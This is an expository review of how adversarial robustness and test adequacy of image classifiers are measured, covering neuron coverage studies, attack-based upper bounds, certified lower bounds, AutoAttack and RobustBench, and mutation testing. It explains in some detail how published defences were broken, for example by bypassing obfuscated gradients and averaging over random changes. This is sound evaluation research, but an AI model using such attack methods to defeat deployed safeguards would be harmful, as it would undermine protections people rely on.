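Dong and colleagues asked whether coverage is related to robustness across networks. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the successful attacks from each method, producing 75 more networks for a total of 100. They then measured every network's coverage using the unchanged, original test set for its dataset.

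They measured robustness in two ways that do not require an attack. The CLEVER score estimates how much a picture can change before the prediction could change, so a higher score means a more robust network. The Lipschitz constant bounds how much the output can change for a given change in the input, so a lower value is better.

They compared the measures with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, τ is the share of network pairs in which the network with higher coverage also has the higher robustness score, minus the share in which it has the lower score. Between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, τ ranged from −0.16 to −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage has the lower CLEVER score in about 65% of pairs, against 50% if the two were unrelated. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation between any coverage metric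 and robustness was a weak one, for strong activation coverage on CIFAR-10.

These results count against the assumption that a network with higher neuron coverage is more likely to be robust. Using coverage to pick the more robust of two networks would have given the wrong answer more often than the right one. But the results do not show that coverage is a bad way to grade test sets, because a good grade should reflect the share of a model's failures that the test set finds, and that share can be unrelated to how many failures the model has.

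In an invented example with 1,000 items and no false failures, coverage always equals the share of failures found, so it measures the test set's adequacy perfectly.

| Model | True robust accuracy | True failures | Failures found | Share found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 80% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| J | 80% | 200 | 180 | 90% | 90% |
| K | 40% | 600 | 300 | 50% | 50% |
| L | 40% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 90% |

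In this example, the correlation between coverage and true robust accuracy is exactly zero. Yet an evaluator who knew the coverage could calculate each model's true number of failures by dividing the failures found by the coverage. A study designed like that of Dong and colleagues would correctly report no relation between coverage and robustness, even though coverage would be a perfect measure of test-set adequacy.

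Software engineers would not expect such a correlation either. If one test suite runs 90% of the statements in one program and 60% in another, it has tested the first more thoroughly, but the first program could still have more faults.

Other features of the study limit what its correlations can show. The fixed test sets contained ordinary pictures, which the networks mostly classified correctly, so the first experiment did not measure how well a hostile test finds failures. The CLEVER score is an estimate, and for one family of networks Dong and colleagues calculated it from only 50 pictures because of the computation required. Errors in either measure tend to move a correlation towards zero. Of the 100 networks, 75 are retrained copies of the other 25, so the study has fewer than 100 independent cases.

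Dong and colleagues suggest that the criteria may be too weak to separate robust from fragile networks. They cite a 2019 paper by Li, Ma and colleagues, which found adversarial examples spread throughout the regions that coverage criteria define. This finding is more relevant to adequacy than the correlations are. In the toy case above, picture 2 gives neuron 1 of model A an output of 1.5. An altered version of the picture might give an output of 1.6 and the wrong label. Both outputs lie in the section from 1 to 2, so if the test set already includes picture 2, adding the altered version doesn't increase that neuron's coverage. If adversarial examples lie in nearly every section, a test set can cover every section and still miss most failures.

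### One model, many test sets

To find out whether coverage is a good measure of test-set quality, one has to keep the model fixed and vary the test set. Harel-Canada and colleagues did this with eight networks for digits, small photographs and driving scenes. They used PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that alters the prediction, to generate 2,095 test sets of 100 pictures each.

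Keeping the number of pictures constant matters because adding pictures to a test set can raise neuron coverage but never lower it, and can also expose more failures. If a study compared sets of 10 pictures with sets of 1,000, coverage and the number of failures found would rise together even if coverage gave no information beyond the size of the set.

Ordinary attacks barely change coverage, so the researchers added a term to each attack that makes it activate neurons more evenly. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on a picture $x$ with label $y$, the procedure looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

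$$c\cdot L\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)+\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty+\lambda\sum_{l}\mathrm{div}\big(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta),U\big).$$

The first term, weighted by $c$, is small when the network $h$ misclassifies the image. The second is the largest change to any pixel. The third measures how far the outputs of each chosen layer $l$ are from a uniform distribution $U$, in which all neurons are equally active. A higher $\lambda$ gives more weight to even activation, which usually raises coverage.

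Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds gave 64 combinations. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with attack success in only 2 of them and a negative correlation in 33. A strong correlation is a demanding requirement, and 23 combinations had a positive correlation of some size. But the results were also inconsistent, so an evaluator could not know in advance whether higher coverage meant more failures found or fewer. For one digit network at a threshold of 0.2, the correlation was 0.76 under the Carlini-Wagner attack and −0.16 under PGD.

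Harel-Canada and colleagues also scored how natural the altered pictures looked, using two measures from research on image generators. One of these compares the altered pictures with the originals using another network's internal values. Higher coverage went with more natural pictures in only 1 of 64 results, and with less natural pictures in 44. Raising coverage also tended to push the predictions towards particular labels, so test sets that covered more neurons produced a narrower range of predictions.

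This is better evidence against coverage as a grade than the results across 100 networks, but the researchers raised coverage by adding a term that competes with the attack's original aim. The average attack success rate fell from 65% at $\lambda=0$ to 53% at $\lambda=1$ and 35% at $\lambda=100{,}000$. Some of the negative correlation may therefore come from weaker attacks rather than from a general tendency of high-coverage tests to find fewer failures. The PGD test sets also used three different limits on pixel changes, so they did not all test robustness to the same set of changes.

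The experiment shows more clearly that, for these networks and attacks, developers should not generate tests by maximising neuron coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion. They stress that they found a lack of correlation, and they warn against using coverage as the objective when generating tests, but they do not call it useless.

About 23% of the study's test sets had a 100% attack success rate, so higher neuron coverage could not have meant fewer missed failures on those images. An evaluator who treated low coverage as proof of a weak test could have rejected some of the study's strongest attacks.

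### Does coverage help when developers retrain?

Much of the early case for coverage was that developers could improve networks by retraining them on the failures found. The DeepXplore paper, as Yan and colleagues quote it, reports that retraining on DeepXplore's inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%. A test set's value for retraining is separate from its adequacy as a test. A test set that finds every failure of a network could still be poor training material, because the result of retraining also depends on how the developer trains the network and on which other examples it sees.

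Dong and colleagues tested whether the change in coverage from adding adversarial images to the test set correlated with the change in robustness after retraining. The only significant correlation was negative, and it appeared on CIFAR-10 for a metric that counts the neurons that have ever been among the most active in their layer. On CIFAR-10, robustness also improved more when retraining better preserved the original network's accuracy, so the quality of the retraining may matter more than the coverage of the images.

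Yan and colleagues started with the original training data and added 250 attacked pictures at a time, chosen to increase coverage as much as possible. They repeated this ten times and trained a network on each resulting set. Coverage rose along the sequence, but robustness did not rise steadily with it. The correlations between their 12 versions of coverage and 11 attack-based measures all lay between −0.4 and 0.4. Because they measured the coverage of training data, the experiment does not show whether a high-coverage test misses fewer failures.

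It also lacks a comparison with pictures that do not raise coverage. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) added one in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, a replication with four datasets and nine networks. They divided generated pictures into those that increased coverage and those that did not, and retrained networks on each kind. The retrained networks did not differ significantly in quality. This is fairly direct evidence that increasing coverage was not what made a picture useful for training, although a non-significant difference does not prove that the two kinds are equally good.

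Both groups also compared DeepHunter, a coverage-guided testing tool, with gradient-based attacks, which found more failures. Yan and colleagues found that training networks on examples from either DeepHunter or PGD, a gradient-based attack, did not protect them against the other method. They attributed this to the kinds of change each method makes, since DeepHunter can rotate and blur pictures while PGD adjusts pixel values. Yang and colleagues tested that explanation by restricting DeepHunter to the kinds of change that gradient methods can make. Training on gradient-based attacks still did not repair the failures DeepHunter found, so the kinds of change cannot be the whole explanation.

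This is the most encouraging result for coverage-guided testing, because it means DeepHunter finds failures that a standard defence doesn't fix. But coverage may not be the reason, since DeepHunter also alters pictures differently from PGD and allows larger changes, many of them clearly visible. Researchers could isolate the effect of coverage by running DeepHunter with the same limits but without using coverage to choose which pictures to keep.

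### What a coverage criterion needs

Researchers have responded to such results by designing more elaborate criteria. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which uses the variances and covariances of neuron outputs (how widely the outputs vary and how far they vary together) instead of thresholds and sections. In a 2026 review of NLC, Kim and colleagues argue that it lacks three properties that any coverage criterion should have.

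Adding a test should never lower coverage, because a new test cannot undo what earlier tests have exercised. A criterion $f$ should therefore satisfy $f(X)\le f(Y)$ whenever test set $X$ is contained in test set $Y$. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its output, which can fall when tests are added. Kim and colleagues give the example of two tests with outputs of +10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5.

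Coverage should also not depend on the order of the tests. Yuan and colleagues had kept the value from falling by ignoring tests that would lower it, but this makes the result depend on order. In the same example, starting with +10 and −10 gives 100, and the other two tests are then ignored. Starting with +5 and −5 gives 25, which rises to 62.5 after adding +10 and −10. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and measured the gap between the highest and lowest NLC as a share of the highest. The gap was 0.84% to 4.22% on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet, depending on the network.

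The third property is a known maximum. If tests have reached 80% of the listed regions, a developer knows that 20% remain to be reached. NLC has no upper limit, so no value indicates that testing is complete. It also adds up the values of all layers, and Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in their experiments. They recommend reporting coverage for each layer separately, as software tools do for each file or function, even though two test sets may then have no clear order if each is better on a different layer.

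Neuron coverage and the three DeepGauge metrics defined above have all three properties because each counts regions from a fixed list. But a criterion can have these properties and still be a poor measure of adequacy. In two of the CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested, 100 unaltered pictures were enough to bring neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 above 96%, even though a test set with no altered pictures does very little to test robustness.

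### Ranking test sets without using coverage

To judge a criterion, researchers need an independent reason to believe that one test set is better than another. Yuan and colleagues assumed that the CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 pictures must be more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies of just 100 pictures, and that a good criterion should therefore score it higher. Kim and colleagues reply that diversity depends on how one measures it. They grouped similar pictures in the full CIFAR-10 test set into 40 clusters and found that 40 well-chosen pictures could represent all of them.

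Yuan and colleagues also assumed that the ordinary test set should score higher than pictures with adversarial changes too weak to alter the prediction. Kim and colleagues checked this with 101 deliberately damaged copies of a network. The ordinary test set distinguished 44 of them from the original, and the altered pictures distinguished 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered pictures are better, but it undermines the assumption that they must be worse.

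One proposal is to compare criteria on nested test sets. If a second set includes the whole first set plus more tests, it cannot be weaker at finding failures, whatever one thinks about diversity. Any criterion that never falls when tests are added will rank such sets correctly or score them equally, so the order alone cannot show which criterion is best. It is more useful to compare how much each criterion rises when the tests are added. If adding 500 copies of a picture raises coverage as much as adding 500 pictures that expose new failures, the criterion is responding to something other than the ability to find failures.

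They also propose comparing criteria on test sets that differ in how well they reveal known faults, either real ones or ones that researchers deliberately put into a network. The faults should include more than adversarial examples, because developers also make mistakes in code and training settings. No comprehensive collection of real neural network faults exists yet, so researchers mostly have to rely on artificial ones.

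### The case for coverage

Defenders of coverage can object that many of these experiments set too high a standard for it. Kim and colleagues criticize NLC, but they also argue that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults. A single test that triggers a fault usually covers less of a program than a broad suite in which every test passes, and nobody concludes from this that statement coverage is worthless. Similarly, a set of adversarial examples may reveal many failures in one small region and still have low coverage. A developer who used only that set would learn little about the network's behaviour on ordinary or borderline inputs.

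Researchers also disagree about whether coverage predicts quality in conventional software. Yan and colleagues say that many earlier studies have firmly established a link between code coverage and software quality. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite a finding by Inozemtseva and colleagues that code coverage does not correlate strongly with the ability to detect defects. If the second view is right, neuron coverage falls short of a standard that code coverage also fails to meet, even though engineers still find code coverage useful.

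Coverage requires no labels, and a percentage of listed regions is easy to understand and gives developers a target. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers could concentrate on the neurons or layers responsible for faulty behaviour, since full coverage is rarely practical even in ordinary software. However, coverage can take a lot of computing time. Dong and colleagues used 4,150 of their roughly 6,100 hours of graphics-processor time to calculate metrics, and the coverage criteria took the most time.

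The argument is strongest when coverage is low. If no test input pushes any neuron above its training range, strong activation coverage is zero, and the developer knows that the test has left out a whole kind of internal behaviour. Whether that matters depends on the claim, and the NAttack results show that an attack can succeed on every picture without reaching most of those regions. High coverage shows only that the test reached the listed regions at least once. Any number of failures may remain inside them, as with full branch coverage in the postage program.

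## Weak attacks and the bounds they place on robustness

Coverage does not show how many failures a test missed, but the score under an attack does limit the true robust accuracy from one side. Suppose the labels are right, every changed input stays within the allowed changes and the scoring is correct. For item $x_i$, let $S_i\subseteq\Delta$ be the set of changes that the attack tried. A model that is correct under every change in $\Delta$ is also correct under every change in $S_i$, so

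$$\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{for every }\delta\in\Delta\right]\ \le\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{for every }\delta\in S_i\right],$$

and averaging over the $n$ items gives

$$R_n(f)\le\hat R_n(f).$$

An attack can overstate robust accuracy on the test items by missing failures, but it can't understate it. Even accuracy on unaltered pictures is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it is the score under an attack that changes nothing. Running more attacks can lower the bound but never raise it, provided the evaluator counts an item as a failure when any attack breaks it. Averaging the attacks' scores instead gives a looser bound, and Croce and colleagues list this averaging among the criticisms of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

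### Certified robustness as a lower bound

A certificate is a proof that a model gives the right answer to an item under every allowed change. Certified robust accuracy, $L_n(f)$, is the share of items that have such a proof. Since the model is truly robust on all of them,

$$L_n(f)\le R_n(f)\le\hat R_n(f).$$

Wang and colleagues also divide assessment methods into formal verification, which gives lower bounds on robustness, and adversarial testing, which gives upper bounds. The gap between the bounds is the share of items for which the evaluator has found neither a failure nor a proof of robustness.

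Suppose an attack breaks a model on 420 of 1,000 items and a verifier certifies 390. The other 190 are undecided, so true robust accuracy lies between 39% and 58%. A stronger attack then breaks 70 of the undecided items, and a better verifier certifies another 80. This leaves 40 items undecided and narrows the range to between 47% and 51%. If a second model's robust accuracy on the same items lies between 55% and 70%, it is certainly more robust than the first, although nobody knows the exact figure for either.

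The bounds are sometimes very close. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested an MNIST network trained to be easy to certify. Its developers had reported 96.38% robust accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein's stronger attacks lowered this to 93.96%, and the certified figure was 93.32%, which leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided.

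For larger images and networks, the lower bound is usually much less useful, so Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds on RobustBench. The leading score of 66.56% in its 2021 table is therefore the most that the model's robust accuracy on these images could be, and the table does not rule out a much lower figure.

### Attacking a different network

One easy way to test a network is to alter pictures until they fool another network, then try them on the network being tested. Guo and colleagues did this on ImageNet, using Inception-V3 to make the pictures and testing five versions of ResNet-50, one undefended and four with defences. They also attacked each version directly. All the PGD results below are for the attack that limits the change to each pixel.

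| ResNet-50 version | Unaltered pictures | PGD, transferred | PGD, direct | AutoAttack, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 70.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Denoise | 62.0% | 63.1% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| ALP | 56.2% | 55.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 40.6% | 37.8% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| PAT (adversarially trained) | 74.2% | 26.6% | 5.5% | 0.2% |

The undefended network leads PAT by 44 points on the transferred pictures but trails it by 5.5 points under direct PGD. If both tests used the same limit, as their shared name suggests, the undefended network's true robust accuracy is zero to within rounding, because its upper bound is 0.0%. The transferred test therefore overstated its robust accuracy by 70.6 points. It overstated PAT's by at least 26.4 points, since AutoAttack shows that PAT's true figure is at most 0.2%. The ranking reversed because the transferred test missed far more of the undefended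 network's failures than of PAT's. PAT is at least as robust as the undefended network, but its advantage is at most about 0.2 points.

The transferred scores mostly follow accuracy on unaltered pictures. The four networks other than PAT rank in the same order in both columns, and Denoise does slightly better on the altered pictures than on the originals. For those four, the test mainly measured ordinary accuracy. Guo and colleagues themselves warn that transferred attacks may be a poor indicator of robustness, especially on large datasets.

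On CIFAR-10 the same method gave the undefended network 20.9% and PAT 77.1%, which ranks them correctly. So a transferred test can be right, but an evaluator can't tell from its scores whether it is. The scores also depend on the source network. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on robust networks transfer poorly to non-robust ones, so using a robust source would make undefended networks look more robust than they are.

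Guo and colleagues define "adversarial accuracy on white-box attacks" as the share of altered pictures that the network gets wrong, but "adversarial accuracy on black-box attacks" as the share it gets right. By the first definition, the undefended network's score of 0.0% would mean that it made no mistakes under white-box attack. But they treat higher values as better for both kinds of attack when they discuss the results, so the figures must be shares of correct answers.

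### Defences that failed re-evaluation

Many published defences owed their good scores to attacks that failed for technical reasons. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine ICLR 2018 defences whose developers claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design denied the attacker a usable gradient. Input changes that fool such a network still exist, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) points out, so only the measured accuracy has improved.

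Some of these defences clean up a picture before classifying it, using a step $g$ that has no useful derivative. Because $g(x)$ is close to $x$, Athalye and colleagues ran the whole model forwards as usual but ignored $g$ when computing the gradient backwards. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Other defences make random changes to the picture or the network, so for these they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partially, reducing it to 55%. These figures exclude the effect of any adversarial training added to the defences.

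Adversarial training held up much better. Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, one of the two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy, and Croce and Hein's later attacks lowered this only to 44.04%.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that an attack is failing:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
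- The attack does not reach 100% success even with no limit on the changes.
- Random sampling finds failures where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

Each sign conflicts with a property that true robust accuracy or a well-functioning attack must have. Allowing larger changes, for example, can't make a model more robust. But an attack can miss many failures without showing any of the signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers for treating the list as conclusive when it does not cover every case.

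By 2020, nearly all new defences came with results from adaptive attacks, which evaluators design for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. They broke all thirteen using well-known techniques. The developers had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own.

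One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the picture alter which outputs are kept, so a gradient is valid only very close to the picture. The developers had run gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% robust accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated instead of steadily improving. They then estimated the general slope by averaging over 20,000 random changes to the picture at each step. After 100 such steps, accuracy was 0.16%, so the defence had removed the benefit of adversarial training.

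Stronger tests have since lowered robustness claims for language-model defences as well.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines were producing poor evaluations. They wanted a test that needs no tuning for each new defence. Two of AutoAttack's four procedures are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, starting large and halving it when progress stalls. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients.

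The two versions of PGD differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient almost vanishes when a network gives nearly all its probability to the right label. A developer can cause this by multiplying all the network's scores by 1,000, which changes none of its decisions. Croce and Hein therefore introduced a loss based on a ratio. For a picture with correct label $y$ and label scores $z_i$, it is

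$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10 for the right label and 7 and 5 for the next two, the loss is $-3/5$. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it at $-3/5$, so the attack still has a slope to follow. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at particular wrong labels. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.00% with the ratio loss.

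Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from an attack that needed much more computation. The original tests therefore missed failures, and AutoAttack may have missed some too. Croce and Hein propose it only as a minimal test for new defences.

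Another network from the developers of k-Winners-Take-All illustrates the difference. Every figure below is a valid upper bound on the same network's robust accuracy.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 79.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Developers' own evaluation | 52.4% |
| PGD version with cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| PGD version with the ratio loss | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
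| AutoAttack (failures from all four procedures) | 18.50% |
| Square Attack with 30 random starts | 7.40% |

FAB found nothing. The black-box search did better than the three gradient-based attacks, which is one of the five warning signs. Croce and colleagues therefore added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. RobustBench flags such entries. It also has a column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found, so outside researchers can correct a score by submitting a better attack.

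RobustBench also excludes models whose gradients are zero, models with random components, and models that run an optimisation loop while classifying, because standard attacks are unreliable on all of these. In effect, these rules define the models for which AutoAttack is meant to be an adequate test. A good AutoAttack score is weaker evidence of robustness for any other model.

AutoAttack is still the usual choice in 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that obfuscated gradients are unlikely to inflate its scores, because Square Attack needs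 no gradients. This argument is reasonable for most networks, but the fall from 18.50% to 7.40% shows that one run of Square Attack can miss many failures.

### Does one standard attack suit every benchmark?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object that AutoAttack's usual changes, up to 8 steps out of 255 per pixel, are unrealistically strong. They trained simple detectors to recognise altered pictures from their frequency patterns and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped detection. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack each fooled an undefended network on every picture. One detector detected all of AutoAttack's pictures but missed 53% of DeepFool's and 43% of Carlini-Wagner's. They also found that AutoAttack's pictures became easier to detect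 as resolution increased, so they doubt that results on small pictures apply to practical uses.

AutoAttack fooled the network on every picture, so it missed none of the network's own failures. But adding a detector creates a different system, and AutoAttack was the weaker test of that system. The comparison is not quite fair, because DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest overall change instead of using the same limit on each pixel. The detector easily caught AutoAttack's pictures, but it might not stop an attacker who knew about it. Another detector's developers claimed that it caught 71.4% of attacks within the same limit. When Tramèr and colleagues adapted their attack to that detector, every picture fooled the classifier and the detector caught none.

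*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on several qualities, uses FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack pushed nearly all its networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, leaving little to compare. If a network's true robust accuracy is below 10%, a much higher score from a weaker attack with the same limit on the size of changes consists mostly of failures the attack missed. Differences between such scores may reflect how hard the networks are to attack with PGD rather than how robust they are. Lowering the limit is a safer way to spread the scores out, because the evaluation can still use the strong attack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* does this by running AutoAttack at limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also favours testing across a range of limits, on the grounds that a failed attack can be mistaken for real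 robustness when only one limit is tested.

### A shared attack or a fitted one

A shared attack makes scores easier to compare. Every model faces the same search with the same settings, so a developer can't gain an advantage by using a weaker attack, and anyone can repeat the test. But developers may adapt new defences to a well-known attack, perhaps without intending to. Croce and colleagues invite outside evaluations partly for this reason.

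A fitted attack usually misses fewer failures, because the evaluator studies how the defence works and aims at its weakest part. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate this, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. But the result then depends on the evaluator's skill and effort. Suppose one network keeps 60% accuracy under AutoAttack and another keeps 55%, and a researcher then spends a month attacking the first and lowers its accuracy to 40%. The second network now looks more robust, but a month's work might have lowered its accuracy just as far.

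*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses an automatic search to build its combination of attacks, instead of choosing them by hand. The resulting combination may find more failures in the same computing time, but it can include only attacks that the designers gave the search.

A shared attack best supports the claim that one model withstands that attack on more items than another. It supports a ranking by true robustness only if we have reason to think it misses similar numbers of failures on both models, which is more plausible for two adversarially trained networks than for an unfamiliar defence. For a particular defence, a fitted attack gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, and its failure to break the model is stronger evidence of robustness. To claim that robust accuracy on the items is at least 50%, a developer needs certificates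 for at least half of them.

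## Checking a test against models with known faults

Few large networks have certificates for many items, so an evaluator seldom knows how many failures a test has missed. One way to check the test is to run it on a model with deliberately planted faults. If the test doesn't expose them, a clean result on the real model is weak evidence of robustness. This check doesn't require trusting the real model or knowing its true robust accuracy, but it does assume that natural faults are about as easy to find as planted ones.

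### Damaging copies of a network

Software engineers call this approach mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, each with one small change, and count how many copies the tests distinguish from the original. In the postage example, one changed copy, or mutant, might waive postage only for orders above 50 euros, while the correct program also waives it at exactly 50 euros. Test orders of 20 and 80 euros don't detect this mutant, but an order of exactly 50 euros does, which is called "killing" the mutant.

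For an image classifier, the procedure has four steps:

1. Make mutants of the trained network, for instance by adding noise to some weights, switching off a neuron or removing a layer.
2. Discard mutants that behave exactly like the original, since no test could kill them, and mutants so badly damaged that almost any picture kills them.
3. Run the test set on the original and on every remaining mutant. A picture kills a mutant if the original classifies it correctly and the mutant does not.
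4. Divide the number of mutants killed by the number of mutants.

DeepMutation++, a widely used tool, discards a mutant if its accuracy is below 90% of the original's, or if it misclassifies more than 20% of the inputs that the original gets right. For a test set $T$ and a set of mutants $M$, the mutation score is

$$\mathrm{MS}(T,M)=\frac{\left|\{M_i\in M:\ \text{at least one } x\in T\text{ kills } M_i\}\right|}{|M|}.$$

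*DeepMutation* (2018), one of the first papers to apply mutation testing to neural networks, counts class by class instead:

$$\mathrm{MS}_{\text{class}}(T,M)=\frac{\sum_{M_i\in M}k_i}{|M|\times|C|}.$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of classes, and $k_i$ is the number of classes in which some picture in $T$ kills mutant $M_i$. *TEASMA* illustrates the difference with four pictures of digits: a 3, a 5, another 3 and a 7. The original network classifies all four correctly. One mutant gets the first two wrong, and a second mutant gets all four wrong. The table adds a third definition from the literature, the share of mutants that a picture kills, averaged over all the pictures.

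| Definition | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mutants killed | 2 / 2 | 1.00 |
| Share of mutant and class pairs killed | (2 + 3) / (2 × 10) | 0.25 |
| Average share of mutants killed per picture | (1 + 1 + ½ + ½) / 4 | 0.75 |

These pictures could never score above 0.3 under the second definition, because they show only three of the ten digits. Under the third definition, adding a picture that kills neither mutant lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.6, even though the larger set exposes just as many mutants. A mutation score therefore means little unless the evaluator states which definition they used.

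### Damage before or after training

Developers can also put the fault into the training data or the training program and then retrain the network. DeepMutation included both kinds of damage. DeepCrime, a later tool, works only before training, and its 24 kinds of damage come from studies of real faults in deep learning systems. For example, it can mislabel some training examples, lower the learning rate or replace the loss function. *DeepMetis* (2021), which extends a test set so that it kills more mutants, uses DeepCrime partly because its faults are based on real ones.

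Retraining is slow, and DeepCrime trains the original and each mutant several times because two training runs of the same program produce slightly different networks. It then uses a statistical test to decide whether the test set distinguishes each mutant from the original. In a trial on LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, *TEASMA* reports that mutation analysis took under 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and over 123 hours with DeepCrime.

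The extra cost might be worthwhile if retrained mutants behaved much more like networks with real faults. To find out, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, collected 86 reproducible faults, each with a faulty and a corrected version. They made mutants from the corrected versions with both tools and trained each network five times. For every test input $t$, they calculated the share of runs in which the corrected network was right and the damaged one wrong. Call this share $p_M(t)$ for a mutant and $p_F(t)$ for the real fault. Their two measures are

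$$\text{coupling}=\frac{\sum_t\min(p_M(t),p_F(t))}{\sum_t p_M(t)},\qquad \text{similarity}=\frac{\sum_t\min(p_M(t),p_F(t))}{\sum_t\max(p_M(t),p_F(t))}.$$

Suppose a test set has three pictures, with shares of 0.4, 0 and 0 for the mutant and 1, 0.8 and 0.2 for the real fault. Coupling is 0.4/0.4, or 1, because the picture that kills the mutant also reveals the real fault. Similarity is only 0.4/2, or 0.2, because the real fault affects pictures that the mutant handles correctly.

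DeepCrime did better on both measures. Its mutants had the highest median similarity for 64 of the 86 faults, counting ties in its favour. But similarity was low for both tools, with medians for individual kinds of damage of about 0.15 to 0.25 for DeepCrime and below 0.20 for DeepMutation++. Coupling was higher. Most of DeepCrime's medians were above 0.50, and DeepMutation++'s best was about 0.50. The coupling figures partly reflect how severe the real faults were, because almost any mutant will be strongly coupled to a fault that makes a network fail on nearly every picture.

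Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) later tried to imitate retrained mutants without retraining. In *TensorMutation*, they made 25,252 pairs of original and retrained models from 71 classifiers. They set aside nine classifiers for testing and used pairs from the rest to train a network that predicts how a given training fault would change a model's weights. On 12 subjects with real faults, the resulting mutants resembled the faults significantly more than DeepMutation++'s mutants did, but not significantly more than random weight changes of the same overall size. Twelve subjects are too few to rule out a difference, but the size of a weight change may matter more than its type.

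### Calibrating the score

A mutation score could predict how many faults a test set will find even if the mutants look little like real faults. *TEASMA* investigates this using eight combinations of seven networks and six image sets, which range from handwritten digits to ImageNet.

The method first needs a list of faults. One fault can cause many wrong answers, so it takes the pictures that a network misclassifies, groups them by their visual features and treats each cluster as one fault. This gave 307 faults for the smallest digit network and 3,118 for the ImageNet network. A test set detects a fault if it includes at least one picture from the cluster, so the fault detection rate is

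$$\mathrm{FDR}(T)=\frac{\text{number of clusters with at least one picture in } T}{\text{number of clusters}}.$$

An engineer then calibrates an adequacy score on the training set, which already has labels. The engineer draws 300 random subsets at each of many sizes, adding sizes until the detection rates range from nearly 0 to nearly 1. After calculating the adequacy score and detection rate of every subset, the engineer fits a function that predicts the rate from the score. The function can be a straight line, a quadratic, an exponential or a regression tree, which divides the scores into ranges and predicts the average rate within each.

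For a new test set, the engineer calculates the score with the same mutants and reads the predicted rate and its 95% prediction interval off the curve. This doesn't require labels for the new pictures, so the engineer can avoid labeling a set that is likely to miss most faults.

*TEASMA* evaluates three coverage measures as well as the class-by-class mutation score. It leaves out neuron coverage, which earlier studies found to be unrelated to the number of faults detected.

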